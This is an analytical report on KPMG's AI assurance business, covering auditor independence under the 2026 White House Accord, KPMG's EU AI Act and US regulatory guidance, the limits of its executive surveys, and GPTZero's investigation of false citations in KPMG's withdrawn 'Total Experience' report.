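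The outside checks were weaker than KPMG's own. The Irish Times reports that Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, said audit firms don't have to report this kind of misconduct. Individual partners are supposed to report themselves to their professional body, which this partner did. KPMG says it raised the matter with the regulator voluntarily. The regulator decided to take no further action until the professional body began disciplinary proceedings.

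### Independence and the White House Accord

Regulators limit what KPMG may sell to companies it audits, because an assurance report is useful to outsiders only if the firm that wrote it was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. For example, if KPMG designed an AI system that classified a client's revenue and then audited the client's accounts, it would be checking its own work.

KPMG's ties to AI companies raise a similar problem. In July 2026 it announced an alliance with OpenAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *KPMG and OpenAI bet the future of software is 'headless'*). The two companies plan to develop business software in which people do most of their work through AI, according to *KPMG working with OpenAI on new enterprise tech model* (Gaetano, 2026). KPMG LLP also names Google among the companies whose platforms support its AI Trust services. KPMG could still assess OpenAI's or Google's models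 honestly, but it would have something to lose from a harsh assessment.

This became a practical question on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

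The companies must set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so an auditor could sign a contract before its client has settled those standards. The companies also write the standards themselves, so a company with lenient standards could get a favourable report more easily than one with strict standards.

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She says two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, independent quality reviews and disclosure of commercial relationships before an audit starts. Auditors, in her view, need expertise both in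 how models behave and in how to evaluate controls and evidence, because neither alone is enough to assess every part of an AI system.

Desai has an interest in this because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and tighter rules on who may audit would favour firms that already have accreditation. KPMG is also a Schellman customer, since Schellman certified KPMG LLP, KPMG International and KPMG Canada. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor at A-LIGN, another assessment firm, similarly argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful rivals. Both would gain from the rules they propose, but the gap Desai describes is real, and it matters more when large firms with many other lines of business compete for the work. KPMG's rival EY is already advising boards on the Accord with *What boards need to know about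 the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), a guide to how directors can oversee AI more actively.

KPMG would meet some of Desai's conditions more easily than others. It has long experience of testing controls and weighing evidence. For technical work, KPMG Switzerland already relies partly on an outside company, LatticeFlow, to help validate models. Their methods range from examining a model's internals to testing only its outputs, and a frontier developer would have to decide how much access to give them. The disclosure condition would be harder to meet. Unlike the Accord, Desai's proposal would require KPMG to declare its alliance with OpenAI before auditing OpenAI's safety controls, and to explain how it would manage the conflict.

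## KPMG's regulatory advice, its AI surveys and the report it withdrew

KPMG's firms publish free material on AI, including guides to new laws, surveys of executives and reports on how companies use AI. Many readers never hire KPMG, but the publications also bring in clients, and several end with the name of a partner to call. Some are easy to check, because a reader can compare a legal guide with the law, or a report's footnotes with the sources they cite.

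### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses. These include software that sorts CVs for recruiters and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan.

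KPMG's clearest instructions come from its Irish firm. In summer 2026, KPMG (2026) told companies to identify all their uses of AI, assess whether each is high-risk, decide who is responsible, build in controls, and prepare the documentation supervisors are likely to want. KPMG's *Decoding the EU AI Act*, an older American checklist, also starts with an inventory sorted by risk, and adds a gap analysis, a privacy and security review, and staff training.

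Classification is the hardest of these steps. The Irish firm bases its advice on non-binding draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. It tells companies to classify each use case, not just each system, and to consider how people actually use the AI as well as its intended purpose. A company that uses one language model both to summarise meetings and to rank job applicants therefore needs two entries in its inventory, and the second is probably high-risk even if a manager signs off the ranking. KPMG's client workflow gives each system a rating, so a client would have to split some systems into several entries to follow this advice.

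A company's duties also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses one in its work. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. KPMG Law's *AI Act* (2024), a guide that KPMG's German law firm has since updated, makes this distinction harder to follow. Its English text calls deployers "operators", a word the Act uses for both providers and deployers, and calls the provider's duties "vendor obligations". The guide lists what the law requires for high-risk systems, including good data, documentation, human oversight and risk management, but doesn't divide the list by role, so the bank wouldn't know which documents it has to write and which it should get from its supplier.

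In March 2024, KPMG wrote in *Decoding the EU AI Act* (2024) that most AI systems would need to comply by the first half of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, and KPMG Law updated its calendar to match. Its dates mostly agree with those in the law firms Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and Matheson's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, and in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

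| Date | What starts, according to KPMG Law | Does it match the law in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI | Yes, but other provisions also started that day |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content | Yes |
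| 2 August 2027 | "Numerous other provisions", especially on governance, market oversight and enforcement | No, apart from some narrower deadlines |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems | Yes; the original date was 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Yes |

The August 2027 entry in KPMG Law's calendar could mislead a client. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that everything not already in force and not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. A retailer whose chatbot still poses as a person might conclude from the calendar that no one can enforce the rules until August 2027. That month is, however, the new deadline for national authorities to set up "AI laboratories", according to KPMG Law's *Digital Omnibus* (2025). The term probably means regulatory sandboxes, where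 companies can test AI under supervision.

Other parts of the guide are out of date, evidently because KPMG Law updated the calendar without revising the rest. The guide places the transparency duties in Article 52, as an earlier draft of the law did, but they are in Article 50 of the final version. It also advises companies to assess their AI "once the AI Act is finally enacted", although that had happened more than two years earlier.

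KPMG Law's advice on the postponement was sensible. In December 2025, when the delay was only a proposal, KPMG Law advised companies in *Legal changes in 2026* (2025) to prepare for the original dates of EU rules until a postponement was binding. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. A company that followed the advice would have finished preparing about 16 months early, which costs money, but missing the deadline would have been much worse if the proposal had failed.

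The Irish firm's guidance is less helpful on timing. It warns that organisations that delay may face tight timelines and higher costs, but it doesn't give a date for the high-risk duties or mention the postponement. A finance director setting this year's budget would want to know both. KPMG has something to gain if clients act quickly. IFSC.ie's *KPMG Ireland Launches New EU AI Hub with Creation of 200 Jobs* describes a Dublin centre that uses the Trusted AI framework and checks clients' AI for gaps against the Act.

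KPMG Law's account of the Omnibus includes some opinion. Its headline is "more efficiency instead of deregulation", and it concludes that the proposals would leave the strict obligations and the high level of protection essentially intact. This is close to the Commission's own case for the reform. Someone who wanted the high-risk rules in 2026 could reasonably object that a duty doesn't protect job applicants until it applies. KPMG Law acknowledges that the parts of the package on cookies and AI training data will be contentious, and it reports that Parliament and the member states rejected the Commission's attempt to drop a registration duty.

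### The US rules

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so KPMG's advice there depends more on predicting policy. *AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (2025) is a short alert by Amy Matsuo, who heads regulatory insights at KPMG LLP. It summarises the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which contains more than 90 recommendations, and three accompanying executive orders. The orders were meant to speed up permits for data centres, promote exports of American AI, and make federal agencies buy "unbiased" language models.

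KPMG reports two recommendations on state AI laws that are in tension. The first is that the federal government should not interfere with a state's right to pass AI laws, as long as they are not "unduly restrictive to innovation". The second is that it should keep AI-related federal money away from states whose rules might make that money less effective. Neither recommendation is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, so a hospital group in a state that lost funding would still have to obey that state's AI law. KPMG expects more lawsuits and more divergence between jurisdictions, which fits this reading, but it doesn't say what this means for a company that operates in several states.

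The procurement order needs more explanation than KPMG gives it. KPMG's fairness test concerns bias against groups of people, whereas the order, whose title refers to "woke AI", is mainly about ideological slant in a model's answers. A supplier could therefore satisfy one without satisfying the other.

KPMG mainly predicted a shift away from federal rules towards industry "self-regulation", and the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 supports that prediction. Matsuo does not argue in the alert that self-regulation would be good or bad. She also gives companies little advice on how to respond, so a company without its own lawyers would learn what Washington wanted but not whether it needed to change anything. The alert has no list of steps like the Irish one, and it ends by inviting readers to contact her or Bryan McGowan.

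### What KPMG's surveys can show

KPMG's surveys attract more attention than its legal guides because they give figures on how companies manage AI. The Global AI Pulse is a quarterly survey of senior leaders. *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026) covers 2,131 leaders in 20 countries, territories and jurisdictions, surveyed between 23 July and 26 August 2026.

The main governance finding concerns what KPMG calls an "AI management layer", which includes controls, accountability and coordination of AI systems. Among organisations that reported an established return on their AI investment, 65 per cent had a formal layer covering the whole enterprise, compared with 10 per cent of those still experimenting with AI. Another 21 per cent of each group had a formal layer covering only some functions, which brings the totals to 86 and 31 per cent.

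*Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) found that firms with clear accountability reported an established return on AI at more than three times the rate of others. In a June press release, *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026), KPMG came close to saying that companies should build an enterprise-wide layer to make money from AI. But the link may have other explanations. A company with two pilot projects doesn't need such a layer and hasn't had time to earn much. After three years, it may have both the layer and the returns because it is further along, even if neither caused the other. Success may also come first, since a board that sees AI making money will probably pay for people to manage it. KPMG could learn more by following the same companies from quarter to quarter to see whether accountability comes before the returns.

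The answers are also self-reports. An executive can say fairly reliably whether a committee exists, who chairs it and how much the company spends, but is a poor judge of whether the controls work and may not want to admit that an expensive programme has failed. Before McGowan's team tested one client's systems and found faulty safeguards, a survey of that client's leaders would probably have recorded the safeguards as in place. In the second quarter, KPMG surveyed leaders of organisations with annual revenues above US$50 million, so the results are of little use for judging small firms.

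Survey answers can still be informative when they concern plans or who is responsible for decisions. In the American edition of KPMG's *AI Pulse Survey Q2* (2026), 32 per cent of respondents said that the chief executive or executive committee was accountable for business decisions made with AI. Another 34 per cent named a specific top executive, 14 per cent a business unit leader and 10 per cent a central AI committee. Top executives were therefore accountable in about two-thirds of these organisations, though which executives varied.

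In the same edition, the most popular way to limit the risks of AI agents, chosen by 52 per cent, was to have a person validate the output without overseeing each action or decision. If McGowan is right that checking the final output comes too late, the most common safeguard among large American companies misses the errors that agents make along the way. McGowan sells the alternative, and the page for the third-quarter survey also advertises KPMG's help in building trust into AI. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but KPMG chooses the questions, and it has little reason to ask whether companies that bought governance services got their money's worth.

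KPMG's 2025 study with the University of Melbourne, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, has a stronger design for what it measures. University researchers led the study and surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, of whom 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems. People are the best available source on their own willingness to trust something, whereas an executive's claim about return on investment could be checked against accounts. The sample was also much larger and drew on the general public, who have no AI programme to defend.

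Having a university lead the study reduces KPMG's influence over the questions and the analysis, but KPMG was still a partner and uses the study to find clients. The 46 per cent figure also doesn't measure whether AI deserves trust. If people had good reasons to be cautious, a campaign that raised the figure to 70 per cent without improving the systems would leave them worse off.

### The withdrawn report

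KPMG International's report *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, published in October 2025, summarised KPMG's long-running study of customer experience and added short case studies, country by country, of organisations that were supposedly using AI agents. On 12 June 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false citations, published its investigation of the report, *Chasing the Hallucinations*. KPMG withdrew the report that month.

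GPTZero reviewed all 45 citations, each given in support of a case study. It first checked whether the cited source existed as described. For the 33 citations it could match to a likely source, it then checked whether that source supported KPMG's claim. The table combines the results of both checks.

| Does the citation match a real source? | Citations | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
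|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes ("exist") | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real source likely, some details wrong ("unsure") | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Real source likely, details badly wrong ("hallucination") | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Too vague to tell | 12 | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 14 |

Press reports often led with the most striking number. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, for example, reported that 40 of the 45 titles were fake. The figure comes from GPTZero, which also found a probable real page behind 28 of those 40 citations, so fewer sources were invented than the figure suggests. Whether the sources supported KPMG's claims matters more than whether their titles were right. Six of the 16 "hallucinations" led to a source that fully supported KPMG's claim, while only one of the five good citations did. Someone who checked only that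 the sources existed would have missed much of what was wrong.

The errors mostly made ordinary technology look like AI agents. KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that the East Japan Railway Company used agents to recommend trips and predict disruption, but the release doesn't mention AI. The agents mentioned in the source on the Dutch telecoms company KPN are human. In another case study, KPMG said the Austrian electricity company Verbund had AI agents that manage smart appliances and electric car charging. The closest source describes an investment by Verbund's venture capital arm in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up that works at commercial and industrial scale.

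UBS, Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and an NHS body disputed what KPMG had written about them. In all four cases, GPTZero also found that the likely source did not support KPMG's claim. GPTZero has an interest in finding false citations, and it admits that its tool wrongly flags some real ones. However, it publishes its verdict and likely match for each citation, so anyone can repeat the work. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*, the Financial Times also verified the inaccuracies.

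It is less certain how much of the report AI wrote. GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agents, and that the tool invented some. The best evidence is the pattern of mistakes. A careless person might copy a date wrongly, but would be unlikely to paraphrase title after title or list a topic as an author. Citations 32 to 40 have a different format and include four of the five good citations, which suggests that another tool or a human editor handled them. GPTZero's AI detector also rated several case studies as probably AI-generated, but that is weaker evidence because such detectors make mistakes.

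The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), catalogued on 30 June, lists the system used and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) states as fact that AI generated the errors, in a summary labelled "AI generated". Neither GPTZero nor the database reports an outcome for KPMG's internal review, so it is hard to say whether KPMG's authors broke its rules on AI or followed rules that were too weak.

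If AI did produce the case studies, KPMG failed several of its own pillars, most clearly accountability. The 2023 wording then in force called for human oversight and responsibility, and somebody could have opened the 45 sources in an afternoon. The report would also have failed on data integrity, which requires checking that data are accurate and appropriate, and on reliability, because it was surely less precise than KPMG wanted. If KPMG didn't tell readers that AI had helped to write the report, it would have failed on transparency too. If people made all the mistakes, the pillars don't apply, and the problem is with KPMG's research rather than its use of AI.

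Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered the report, and GPTZero showed ChatGPT and Gemini citing it in their answers. Withdrawing the report doesn't remove its claims from articles already published.

None of this shows that KPMG's surveys are wrong. The 45 citations were all in the case studies, whereas the Pulse figures come from questionnaires, which have different weaknesses. The Melbourne researchers had no known part in the withdrawn report. But one of GPTZero's smaller findings concerns KPMG's survey work. *Total Experience* cited "KPMG research" for the claim that 55 per cent of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, while KPMG's *CEO Outlook*, published the same month, reported that 71 per cent called it "a top investment priority". Both figures could be right, because an executive can call AI a top priority without ranking it first, but a reader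 would need the questionnaires to check.
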